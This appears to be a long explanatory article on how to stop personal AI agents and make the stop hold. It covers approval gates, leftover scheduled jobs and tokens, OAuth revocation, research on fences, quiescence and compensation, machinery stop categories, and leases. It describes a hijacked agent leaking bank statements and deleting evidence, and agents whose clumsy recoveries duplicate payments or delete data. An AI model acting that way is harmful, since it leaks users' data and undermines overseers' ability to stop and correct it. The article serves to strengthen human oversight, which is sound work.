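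If SoundGate is down, the wrapper blocks the action. When SoundGate is running, a held action waits until the user answers. Khan tested a timer that rejects a held action after a set period, which would suit an agent whose user is asleep. SoundGate cannot recall an action it has released or stop work that another service has already accepted.

### What the framework makers have done

None of the framework makers appears to have replied publicly to Khan's study, although their developers had already been working on parts of the problem. A LangGraph maintainer opened an issue about steps that have two pending approvals and run again after the user answers only one. LangGraph has a partial fix, and its developers closed three related bugs in January 2026, but the general issue was still open in July.

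By August, LangGraph had fixed two faults that had made finished work run again after an approval. Khan found that other faults persisted through five releases. In one of them, LangGraph ignored a person's changed answer to an approval request and reused the first answer. A later post on LangChain's forum, *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*, proposes a test requiring storage software to refuse writes from a process that another has replaced.

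LangGraph's pause seems to work as its developers intended. On the same forum, a user called gui asked in *Interrupt parallel branch execution* how a safety check could stop an agent running beside it. Another user replied that the interrupt function is for pausing and resuming and "will never abort a sibling branch". An ordinary software error cancels the other branches, but it also ends the run with a failure, so it works better for a safety check than for a request for approval. In November 2026, LangChain's page on interrupts still had a warning that a resumed step restarts from its beginning, but none that actions on other branches can take effect during a pause.

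## What keeps running after the agent is switched off?

Killing an agent's process stops the program that makes the decisions, but work it has already handed to other programs can continue. Suppose a user asks an agent on a home computer to replace a broken dishwasher. The agent orders one from a shop, asks a sub-agent at another company to book an installer, schedules an email to the landlord, and sets up an hourly check for cheaper models. If the user then kills the agent's process, all four tasks can still go ahead.

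| What is left | Where it is | What it can still do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price check | The computer's own scheduler | Start the agent again at 10:00 | Deleting the schedule |
| Email to the landlord | The mail provider's queue | Go out at 10:00 | Deleting the scheduled message |
| Webhook, an address that the shop's server contacts when the order changes | The shop's server | Wake the agent, or leave an event for its next start | Deleting the webhook |
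| Sub-agent | Another company's server | Book the installer | That company's software |
| Signed-in browser session | A cookie on the computer and a record at the shop | Let any program with the cookie place another order | Ending the session at the shop |
| Copied access token | A script, or the sub-agent | Read and send mail | Revocation by the mail provider, or expiry |
| Order | The shop and the bank | Result in a delivery and a payment | The shop's cancellation process |

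A sub-agent might not depend on the main agent's access at all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that sub-agents can have their own memories and credentials.

### Asking other computers to stop

An agent's software can send other computers a request to cancel their work, but two common standards don't guarantee cancellation. These are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another.

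When an agent makes an ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) request over the web, closing the connection counts as a cancellation. Killing the agent closes the connection, so it should cancel the request too. However, the MCP specification lets a server ignore a cancellation if it has already finished the work or can't cancel it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension sets different rules for long jobs. The server replies with a task number, and the agent's software checks back until the result is ready. Killing the agent stops the checking but not the job. To cancel the job, the software must send a separate request. The server must acknowledge the request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work", so the job may still finish normally. The extension also advises software to save task numbers so that it can resume checking after a crash. If a user killed an agent in the evening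 and restarted it in the morning, it could therefore collect the result of a job from the day before.

A2A is no stricter. The *cancelTask method* page on pub.dev, for an A2A software library, warns that a task may have already finished or may not support cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method* reference page for its own A2A cancel command tells developers to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancelling. A lack of updates is therefore weak evidence that the work has stopped.

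### How an account provider withdraws access

Many mail providers control an agent's access with OAuth, a standard that lets a program into an account without the user's password:

1. The user signs in with the provider and approves the agent's access. This approval is a grant.
2. The provider's authorization server issues two tokens, which are strings of characters that work like keys. An access token opens the mailbox and often expires soon. A refresh token lasts longer and serves only to obtain new access tokens.
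3. The agent's software sends the access token with every request to the mail server.
4. When the access token expires, the software uses the refresh token to get another.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program cancels a token. The program sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that the token was issued to that program and then invalidates it. If the program sends the refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens. If the program sends only the access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and whoever holds the refresh token can use it to get a new access token.

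How quickly a revoked access token stops working depends on how the mail server checks it. Some tokens are only references, so the mail server has to check them with the authorization server on each request, and a revocation takes effect at the next request. Other tokens contain the permission itself, so the mail server can check them on its own, but it doesn't receive notice of a revocation unless the provider has built a separate way to send it. Providers can limit the delay by making these tokens expire quickly. If a token lasts an hour and the agent obtained it at 9:10, revoking the refresh token at 9:20 could still leave the mailbox open until 10:10. A mail server that stores the authorization server's earlier responses to save time can cause a similar delay.

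When asked to revoke a token, the authorization server returns the same success code whether the token was valid or already invalid. A script that submits an old, invalid token can therefore get a success code while the current token still works.

Revoking one grant leaves other grants in place, including any that the user gave a sub-agent separately. It also doesn't cancel work that a service has already accepted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) discusses a purchase that times out before the agent learns the result. Revoking access prevents a second attempt, but the first may have succeeded, so the paper recommends treating the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms what happened.

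### Three true signs of a false stop

A user who has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the process exit might reasonably think that the agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which all three signs are accurate and an effect still follows. It involves a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs under two separate authorizations, A and B:

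1. Under A, the agent puts a message in the worker's queue and makes a reservation with a provider.
2. The user's software cancels the task and receives confirmation.
3. It revokes the token that started the work.
4. It sees that the local process has exited.
5. The worker reads the message and turns the reservation into a final booking.

| Sign | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
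| Confirmed cancellation | The other computer received the request | Whether the work, or anything it started, continues |
| Revoked token | That token no longer works, once the servers know | Other tokens and work already accepted |
| Exited process | One program has ended | Queues, schedules, sub-agents and orders elsewhere |

Shutting down the worker would prevent the booking, but it would also stop jobs that B still authorizes. Zhu and Wang therefore aim for "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original authorization, such as the user's permission for the dishwasher job. Quiescence means nothing can use that authorization to cause a new effect. Other work can continue, and earlier effects remain in place.

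### The cut and the fences

Their shutdown begins with a cut, in which a central record retires the authorization. After the cut, nobody can issue new tokens or delegate new work under it. Work that already has permission can still go ahead, so each provider must also install a fence at the point where it accepts orders, messages or payments. The fence refuses anything that relies on the retired authorization. Because the fences go up after the cut, some actions can arrive in between:

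```
09:20:00  The central record retires the dishwasher authorization
09:20:01  The shop accepts an order that was already on its way
09:20:02  The shop installs its fence
09:20:03  The shop issues a receipt for the 09:20:01 order
09:20:04  Another order arrives under the old authorization and is refused
```

The receipts cover every relevant action that a provider accepted before its fence. Jobs in transit between providers need tracking too. One provider could accurately report an empty outbox just before sending a message, and another could accurately report an empty inbox just before receiving it, so neither report would include the message. Zhu and Wang give each handoff a unique number and require a record of how it ended. A shared worker can continue with a job only if B is sufficient to authorize it and the software has first switched the job to B.

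A separate program examines the evidence and gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every fence is in place and every job is accounted for. "Not quiescent" means the program found something specific that could still act, such as an open job. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, so the program can't determine whether anything could still act. Waiting without new evidence never changes a verdict to "quiescent".

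Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation in 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker process scheduled an effect, confirmed a cancellation and then attempted the effect anyway.

| Measures taken | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and fence, followed by a restart or an attempt from an outdated process | 2 | Refused in both |

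The other ten cases included shared work, missing evidence and invalid records. All 17 ended as the design required. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified. The test shows that the fence is what blocks a late effect in this software. But the effects were harmless entries in a local record, and no real mail provider, shop or bank took part.

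Zhu and Wang also prove that the "quiescent" verdict is never wrong under certain assumptions. The user's software must have a complete list of the places where work could continue, every handoff must leave a record, and no attacker may control the fences or the signing keys. Above all, every provider must install a fence and accurately report what it has accepted. If a provider offers no fence, no reliable expiry date and no way to check the final result, the verdict has to be "indeterminate". Closer outside observation can't solve this, because a provider with a late order waiting may look the same as one with no order waiting.

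Shops and banks have little reason to build fences for their customers' agents, so most personal agents would probably get an "indeterminate" verdict today.

### Delivered but not enforced

Even cooperative providers can report a revocation as complete too early. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) demonstrated this on 16 rented servers. Tool calls passed through eight gateways, checkpoints that each store a copy of an agent's permissions. Two receivers accepted revocation notices, and each forwarded them to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

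That receiver acknowledged the notice and saved it, so the sender recorded a successful delivery, but the receiver's four gateways did not get the notice. Of the 225 test calls, 112 were assigned to those gateways. They let all 112 through, and each call created a file or a database record. The result was identical in all 30 rounds and on a second set of servers. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. The figure of 112 depends on how the researchers divided the traffic, so it does not measure how often revocations fail in practice.

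The researchers also revoked a live agent's access after its first tool call. The agent, which used the older model GPT-4.1 mini, worked on ten file and database tasks. When all the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When some gateways didn't receive the notice, the agent made 344 further calls over another 20 runs, all of which went through and caused 145 changes.

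Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues the notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver saves it.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. A check of the files and databases finds no new effects within a set period.

An "access removed" message could appear after any of the first four, but the researchers call a revocation complete only when the evidence covers the last two.

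This standard is narrower than quiescence because it covers a fixed list of gateways for a limited time and doesn't trace queued jobs or accepted orders. The evidence for it is more realistic, though, because the researchers used existing identity software and produced real changes. In both designs, proof that access has ended must come from the places where actions take effect.

### Withdrawing one branch

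A shutdown can also stop too much. Suppose the dishwasher job and a holiday booking both use the same payments sub-agent, which passes receipts to a bookkeeping sub-agent:

```
user -> dishwasher job -> payments -> bookkeeping
user -> holiday job    -> payments
```

Cancelling the dishwasher job should not break the holiday booking. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each delegation as an arrow in a graph like this one. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from the user. When the user withdraws an arrow *e* from the graph *G*, VERA works out who loses authority:

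```
agents to cut off = reach(G) - reach(G without e)
```

Here, *reach* is the set of agents that the arrows connect to the user. If the user withdraws the arrow from the dishwasher job to payments, payments is still connected to the user through the holiday job, so no agent loses its authority. A cascade, which cuts off everything below the withdrawn arrow, would disable both payments and bookkeeping.

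Withdrawing both arrows into payments should cut off both sub-agents. Software that calculates each withdrawal separately on the original graph would cut off neither, because each calculation leaves the other arrow in place. VERA avoids this by removing all the withdrawn arrows before it calculates what remains.

In recorded runs of sample workflows built with LangGraph, VERA kept the shared agent active in all 320 cases where another chain still authorized it, while the cascade cut it off in all of them. A cascade limited to one organization made the opposite mistake, missing at least one agent in all 880 cases where a withdrawal should have affected an agent outside that organization. These results follow from the definitions and the chosen cases, so they don't show how common either mistake is among real agents.

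Liu and colleagues' VERA determines who should lose access but leaves delivery of the withdrawal to other software, so a gateway could still miss the notice. When the user cancels the dishwasher job, a payment for it might still be waiting in the payments sub-agent's queue. VERA would let the sub-agent keep working for the holiday job, so a fence of the kind Zhu and Wang propose would be needed to refuse the old payment.

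### A shutdown list for users

People with ordinary consumer accounts can't install fences, but they can go through the leftovers by hand:

1. **Schedules.** Turn off the agent's scheduled wake-ups, triggers and webhooks. Look for jobs it has set up elsewhere, such as in the computer's scheduler.
2. **Process.** Stop the agent with the stop control of its framework or vendor, then stop its background programs and sub-agents. Check the schedules again in case the agent added one in the meantime.
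3. **Tokens.** Save the agent's activity log, then remove the agent from the list of connected apps in each account. Delete any passwords or access keys made specially for it. The account page is more dependable than a "disconnect" button in the agent's own software, which may not work once the agent has stopped.
4. **Sessions.** Use "sign out of all devices", where available, in every account the agent opened through a browser. Closing the browser may leave the session valid, especially if the browser runs on a vendor's computer. Change any password the agent has seen.
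5. **Pending orders.** Check shops, banks, booking sites and scheduled emails, and cancel unwanted items there. Look for duplicates too. As Zhou and Zhang point out, two sub-agents that may each buy one item can buy two between them.

This sequence makes the agent less likely to restart or place a new order during the shutdown. If the agent is doing damage, the user should stop the process first. The user may also need to deal with an order about to ship or an email about to go out before the rest of the list.

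Completing the list doesn't prove that everything has stopped. The user can't see whether a revocation has reached every server, or what remains in a sub-agent's queue at another company. If a shop shows no order, it may have rejected the request or may not have processed it yet. Checking the sent mail and bank account again a day later would catch some late effects, but not a job scheduled for the first of next month.

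## In what state should a stopped agent leave its work?

A user who completes the whole shutdown list may still have a half-finished job, which is sometimes worse than one the agent never began. Engineers face the same problem with machines, so they decide in advance what state each machine should be left in.

### Safe does not always mean off

In a typical gas burner, electricity holds the fuel valve open against a spring. When the power fails, the spring closes the valve. The valve on an emergency cooling line often opens instead when it loses power, because the danger there is too little flow.

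Some machines can't safely be switched off while in use. An airliner's flight controls have to work until the aircraft has landed, and a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing. Engineers give such machines spare components and simpler backup modes, so that a fault limits what the machine can do without stopping it.

Operators must shut down a chemical plant in sequence. If they cut the power to everything at once, a reaction that gives off heat may continue without its cooling pumps until the pressure bursts a vessel. They shut off the raw materials first, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and switch off the pumps last. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) warns that an abrupt stop can cause the release operators are trying to prevent.

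The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't define a safe state. Of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies what a stop must preserve or when the system may start again.

An agent's safe state also depends on the job. An agent can leave an inbox half-sorted with little harm. An agent that reminds its user to take medicine is more like the ventilator, because stopping it is safe only if the user knows the reminders have ended. Changing a booking is more like shutting down the chemical plant, because the order of the steps matters.

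### The three stop categories

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), also known as IEC 60204-1, is an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Its three stop categories can be translated for agents as follows:

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the process and block its actions |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Finish or reverse the current step, then end the run |
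| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause the run and keep its state |

Universal Robots' *Glossary* distinguishes two ways to stop a robot arm. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm follows its path until it stands still and then loses power. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system has a fault, because a controlled stop needs a working controller.

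wenglor's *Stop Category*, a page by a sensor maker, permits categories 0 and 1 in dangerous situations but reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. Even a category 0 stop takes time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down. An agent's in-flight actions are similar, because they may still take effect after the kill.

A category 0 stop for an agent requires killing its process and having a gate or the account provider block its actions, because queued work and copied tokens can remain after the process ends. For a category 1 stop, the developer must decide which actions make up one step and how long the agent may take to finish it.

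In practice, an agent may not get the kind of stop its developers intended. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that run in containers. LangGraph's production server allows running work 180 seconds to finish after a stop request, but Docker, which runs the containers, kills them after 10 seconds by default. All eight deployments that the researchers could check had kept the default. Any work that needs more than 10 seconds to finish therefore gets a category 0 stop instead of a category 1 stop.

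Of 56 systems that pause for a person's answer, 23 would lose the paused run in a restart. A kill would leave outside resources, such as rented computing environments, running in 14 of the 22 systems that create them. Those 14 either had no way to release the resources or released them only in shutdown code, which a kill skips.

### Which failure calls for which stop

Category 2 suits interruptions in which nothing has gone wrong, for example when the user wants to think or a website requires a sign-in. Category 1 suits an agent that has misunderstood its task or is stuck in a loop, provided the framework still works. The framework can then carry out a closing step the developer planned, so the model doesn't have to improvise one. A hung agent can't take part in a controlled stop, so the framework has to kill it and deal with the unfinished step separately.

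A hijacked agent needs a category 0 stop. Suppose a hostile email has made the agent start forwarding bank statements to a stranger. If the framework gives the agent 30 seconds to tidy up, the model will choose its last actions with the attacker's instructions still in its context. It could forward more statements, delete the copies in the sent folder or schedule another run for the next day. Pausing the agent has a similar weakness, because the saved state would also contain those instructions.

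A stopped agent's work still has to be cleaned up, but another program can do it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's actions and reverses them from the log, latest first, without using the model to reason about the failure. If an attacker hijacked the agent, they may have influenced what is in the log, so the program should use only reversals that the developer defined beforehand, and the user should check the result.

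If the framework can't tell a mistake from a hijack, blocking everything is usually the better choice, because the user can often pay to fix a broken booking but can't undo the leak of a bank statement to a stranger.

### A flight change, stopped halfway

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a trip from Thursday to Friday:

```
14:00:00  The agent finds a seat on Friday's flight for $300
14:00:20  It cancels the Thursday ticket
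14:00:25  The user presses stop
14:00:40  It would have bought the Friday ticket
```

At 14:00:25 the user has no ticket at all. What happens next depends on the category:

| Stop | What the agent or framework does | Where it leaves the user |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Nothing more | No ticket, and perhaps a refund on its way |
| Category 1, forwards | Buys the Friday ticket, then ends the run | A Friday ticket, wanted or not |
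| Category 1, backwards | Tries to rebook Thursday, then ends the run | A Thursday ticket, if there is a seat, perhaps at a higher price |
| Category 2 | Keeps the plan and asks the user | No ticket until the user answers, while the fare may rise |

"Do nothing more" can be the worst of these. Suppose the Friday ticket is non-refundable, and that the fare will rise by $200 before the user can buy one by hand. If *p* is the probability that the user still wants the Friday flight, the expected losses are:

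- finishing the purchase: (1 − *p*) × $300
- stopping at once: *p* × $200

Finishing is better if *p* is above 60%. When *p* is 90%, finishing costs $30 on average and stopping costs $180. When *p* is 30%, finishing costs $210 on average and stopping costs $60.

When the user presses stop, *p* is unknown, and the press is itself evidence that the user objects to something. They may have noticed that Friday is the wrong day, or they may only want to stop an unrelated email. The user is probably still looking at the screen, so a short pause with a clear question is a good choice: "Your Thursday ticket is cancelled and you have no Friday ticket. Buy it for $300?" If a watchdog stops the agent at 3 a.m., nobody may be there to answer, so the framework needs a rule that the user chose beforehand, such as completing a purchase below an agreed price.

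None of this applies if the agent may have been hijacked. The framework should then block the purchase even though the user has no ticket, because the attacker may have chosen the flight, the seller or the passenger's name. It should still tell the user at once that the Thursday ticket is gone, preferably in a message that the model didn't write.

### Delaying the point of no return

An action is easiest to undo before it takes effect. An agent can write a draft instead of sending an email, and move a file to the trash instead of deleting it. With delayed sending, the framework holds each outgoing email for, say, ten minutes, and discards any unsent emails if the agent is stopped.

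A draft helps only if something saves it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) typed text into web forms in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting. An abrupt stop could therefore destroy an email that the agent was writing in a browser, unless the mail site had already saved it.

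A transaction extends the delay to a whole task. In databases, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) implements a version for agents. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, while outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole, then either applies the edits and sends what is in the outbox or discards both.

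Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which several steps combined to break a rule, such as summarising a log that contained a secret key and then posting the summary. Cordon caught all 45 before the harmful effect, compared with 14 for methods modelled on existing defences. Undoing the local changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds.

An agent can't complete every job in a shadow copy, because some need real replies from other services. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles actions on those services differently depending on whether they can be reversed. In its travel example, the agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel charges a cancellation fee. The confirmation email can't be recalled, so it isn't sent until every reservation has succeeded.

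Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 simulated shop tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, while most alternatives completed 0–7%. A simpler method that replays work from a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53%. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have been sent and released all 500 that should have been.

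### Reversing what has already happened

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle jobs too long for a single transaction. They called it a saga. The developer divides the job into steps, *T1*, *T2* and so on, and gives each step that might need reversing a compensating action, *C1*, *C2* and so on. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensations in reverse order:

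```
all steps succeed:  T1  T2  T3
T3 fails:           T1  T2  C2  C1
```

Compensation offsets a step but may not restore exactly what was there before. The compensation for cancelling a Thursday ticket is to buy another one, which may cost more or be impossible. A step like that should therefore come last, so that no later step can fail and force its reversal:

1. Place a refundable hold on the Friday seat. Compensation: release the hold.
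2. Pay for the Friday ticket. Compensation: request a refund, perhaps with a fee.
3. Cancel the Thursday ticket.

If the airline allows both bookings at once, the user now has a ticket no matter when the agent stops. At worst, the user pays for two tickets for a while, which is easier to fix than having none.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two adaptations of these ideas for agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the job, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. Both depend on what outside services allow. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services include in their replies the conditions for undoing an action, including any deadline. When a job involves several services, the earliest deadline applies to the whole job. If the airline allows cancellation until midnight but the hotel only until 18:00, the user can cancel the whole trip only until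 18:00.

Snapshots work differently, by saving a copy of files or data and putting it back later. This is simple and fast, but it can erase work that someone has done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit of their own, and then tried to remove only the agent's change:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole snapshot | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 |
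| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |
| Merge the versions | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

The agent's own records also have to match the world after a rollback, so *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together. But a snapshot on the user's computer doesn't include the airline's records. If the framework restored the agent's notes from 14:00:00, the agent would wrongly treat the Thursday ticket as valid.

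### What cannot be undone

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The third condition rules out any message that someone has read. Deleting a leaked bank statement removes a copy, but the reader still knows what it contained. Changing a leaked password prevents further use but doesn't show what an intruder has already done with it. The user also can't reverse what other people did in response to a message, such as selling a concert ticket because the agent had declined an invitation.

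To estimate how common such actions are, Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible. These are draft ratings, and they cover what the tools can do rather than what agents do with them. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings with AI help and changed 73, moving 67 of those towards being harder to undo.

### Agents are poor at repairing their own work

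Letting an agent clean up after its own failure can cause further harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) used recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, to study what happens when an agent's program fails after some of its actions have already taken effect. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent did further harm as it carried on. The rate was about 25% when weighted to represent the whole collection of runs.

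Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. Others deleted data or made a new mistake, such as emptying a shopping basket that the user had filled before the run. In all 30 cases, the damage remained at the end. Almost all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app. Models from 2025 and 2026 had a lower rate, about 15%, but most of those runs came from one small model.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a newer test that included stronger models, collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves and had 12 models continue from the moment after each error. A full recovery required correcting the error and finishing the task without damaging anything else. In tasks with a live simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error. The best model fully recovered in 16% of its attempts without help and in 27% with repair instructions. Fifteen of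 the errors were provably impossible to fix.

In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment, so completing the task was a poor sign of recovery. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that accurate recovery helped agents operating a computer, while weak recovery could derail the task.

Repairs should therefore be small, and the user should see them before they are made if possible. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,130 judgments comparing recovery plans and found that people tended to favour practical, targeted repairs over comprehensive long-term ones. For example, a user left without a plane ticket probably wants a seat on a flight before a review of the agent's booking rules.

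Developers have paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

### Starting again

A stopped agent should stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, from the trade magazine Control Design, notes that a machine must be reset to its initial state after a category 0 stop. Releasing a factory's emergency stop button only permits a restart, and someone must still give the start command.

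Agent software often does the opposite. When Mastouri and colleagues interrupted running work on two systems that used LangGraph's production server, both later resumed it by themselves, between 10 and 221 seconds after the interruption. They also ran the interrupted step again, which can repeat its side effects. After a deliberate stop, such automatic recovery could buy the ticket that the user had just prevented. The framework should therefore record the stop where the agent can't change it, and check that record before any timer, event or supervisor starts a run:

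```
on stop:
    stopped = true
    refuse all side effects

before every run:
    if stopped: do not start

when the user resets the stop:
    discard the old queue of actions
    stopped = false
    start with reading tools only
```

The safe behaviour that Jia and colleagues define for their interruption tests fits this design. The agent holds or cancels pending operations, saves its place, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit confirmation before resuming. An unrelated message from the user, such as a question about the weather, shouldn't count as confirmation.

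When the agent starts again, it needs an accurate record of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three attempts the command ran to the end and produced its side effect. The record should therefore distinguish actions that never started, actions that finished and actions whose outcome is unknown.

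If an agent doesn't know whether an action succeeded, it should check before retrying. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on office and payment tasks. In some runs, an action succeeded but its confirmation never reached the agent. The models completed 83.5% of the tasks in normal runs. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying caused duplicate effects in 53% of runs. In the three workflows where the service recognised repeated requests by a fixed key, retrying with the key caused no duplicates.

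Even an accurate record may be out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a message that is still waiting to go out. Before the agent continues with the flight change, it should find out:

1. Which tickets does the airline show now, and has the bank recorded a payment?
2. Has the user, or another agent, bought a ticket in the meantime?
3. Is the Friday seat still available, and at what price?
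4. Does the user still want to travel on Friday?

The agent can answer the first three questions with read-only tools, but only the user can answer the fourth. If the fare has risen to $500, the approval for $300 no longer covers it, so the agent needs a new one. If the user bought a ticket by hand while the agent was stopped, the agent should delete the rest of its plan.

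## Should an agent's authority expire unless someone renews it?

Stopping an agent or withdrawing its access normally requires a message to get through. If the user has lost their phone or the network is down, no message arrives and the agent carries on. Some devices avoid this problem by acting when an expected signal stops. In a watchdog, that signal comes from a machine, but in similar devices it comes from the person in charge.

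### The pedal at Waterfall

A train's dead-man control is a pedal or handle that the driver must hold in position. If the driver releases it, the power cuts off and the train brakes.

On January 31, 2003, a passenger train from Sydney took a 60 km/h curve near Waterfall at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six passengers. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the official investigation report, the driver had very probably become incapacitated with the train at full power. The dead-man system had not applied the brakes, although it worked when investigators tested it afterwards.

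The driver had to hold the pedal in a middle position, since too much or too little pressure triggered the brakes. Pressing it into place took 84 to 96 newtons, but it then stayed there until the force fell to 39 to 54 newtons. In tests, people heavier than 110 kg could hold the pedal in position with just the weight of their legs, and the driver weighed about 118 kg. An instructor had reported this flaw in 1988, the year the trains entered service.

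Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging it with a flagstick. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled, although maintenance crews may have caused some of them.

A vigilance control requires the driver to act repeatedly instead of applying steady pressure. If the driver does nothing for a set time, it shows a light, then sounds a warning and finally brakes. The train that overturned at Waterfall didn't have one. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the train passing a signal before it overturned, and only the more advanced vigilance controls complete their cycle in under 60 seconds. A study for the inquiry concluded that a type already in use on other trains would have prevented the accident. But the NSW Ministry of Transport did not consider vigilance controls a fully reliable substitute, because a train elsewhere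 could reach a dangerous speed before the cycle ended. Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, says they may also be less effective on busy city lines, where trains run close together and drivers have more to do.

### What to do when contact fails

A train is usually safest standing still, but a drone that stopped its motors when it lost its radio link would fall. So drones are typically set to hover, land or fly back to their starting point.

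Many financial exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect. If a trading firm's connection drops, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders, because the firm can no longer adjust them as prices move. The exchange does the cancelling, so the safeguard works even if the firm's computers have failed. Cancelling open orders does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that has bought one half of a paired trade may be left without the other.

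A spacecraft's command-loss timer restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the spacecraft as unable to receive commands reliably. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* explains that the software then keeps trying to restore contact until a command arrives. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from the NASA laboratory that builds many of these spacecraft, says that after a fault a spacecraft should typically be able to stay safe and ready for commands for two weeks. It should not resume an interrupted routine job by itself, but during a critical event such as entering orbit, finishing the event takes priority. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* provides a stored sequence for continuing the mission if the spacecraft can never receive commands again.

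A personal agent could similarly lose only part of its authority. When contact fails, the gate could block it from sending, deleting or paying, while the framework keeps listening for commands and tries to alert the user.

### Leases

In computing, a permission that expires unless it is renewed is called a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server can't change that file without the computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses contact, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change, so the failure can't block it forever.

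Short leases reduce this delay but need more frequent renewal. In the system Gray and Cheriton studied, a 10-second lease cut the messages needed to keep the copies up to date by 90%, compared with checking on every use. Longer leases saved little more.

In that design, each computer stops using its copy when its own clock shows that the lease has ended. A faulty or hijacked agent may not stop when its lease ends, so the gate or the mail provider has to enforce it.

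An OAuth access token expires like a lease, so a thief who has copied only that token can use it for a limited time. Expiry doesn't limit an agent whose software also holds a refresh token, because the software can renew the access without anyone's approval.

### How much can happen before a lease ends

Suppose contact fails when a lease has *L* seconds left, and the agent takes at most *r* actions per second. The gate refuses every action after the lease ends, so at most *r* × *L* more can pass through it. Another *k* actions may already have passed the gate and still be in flight:

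```
further actions <= r × L + k
```

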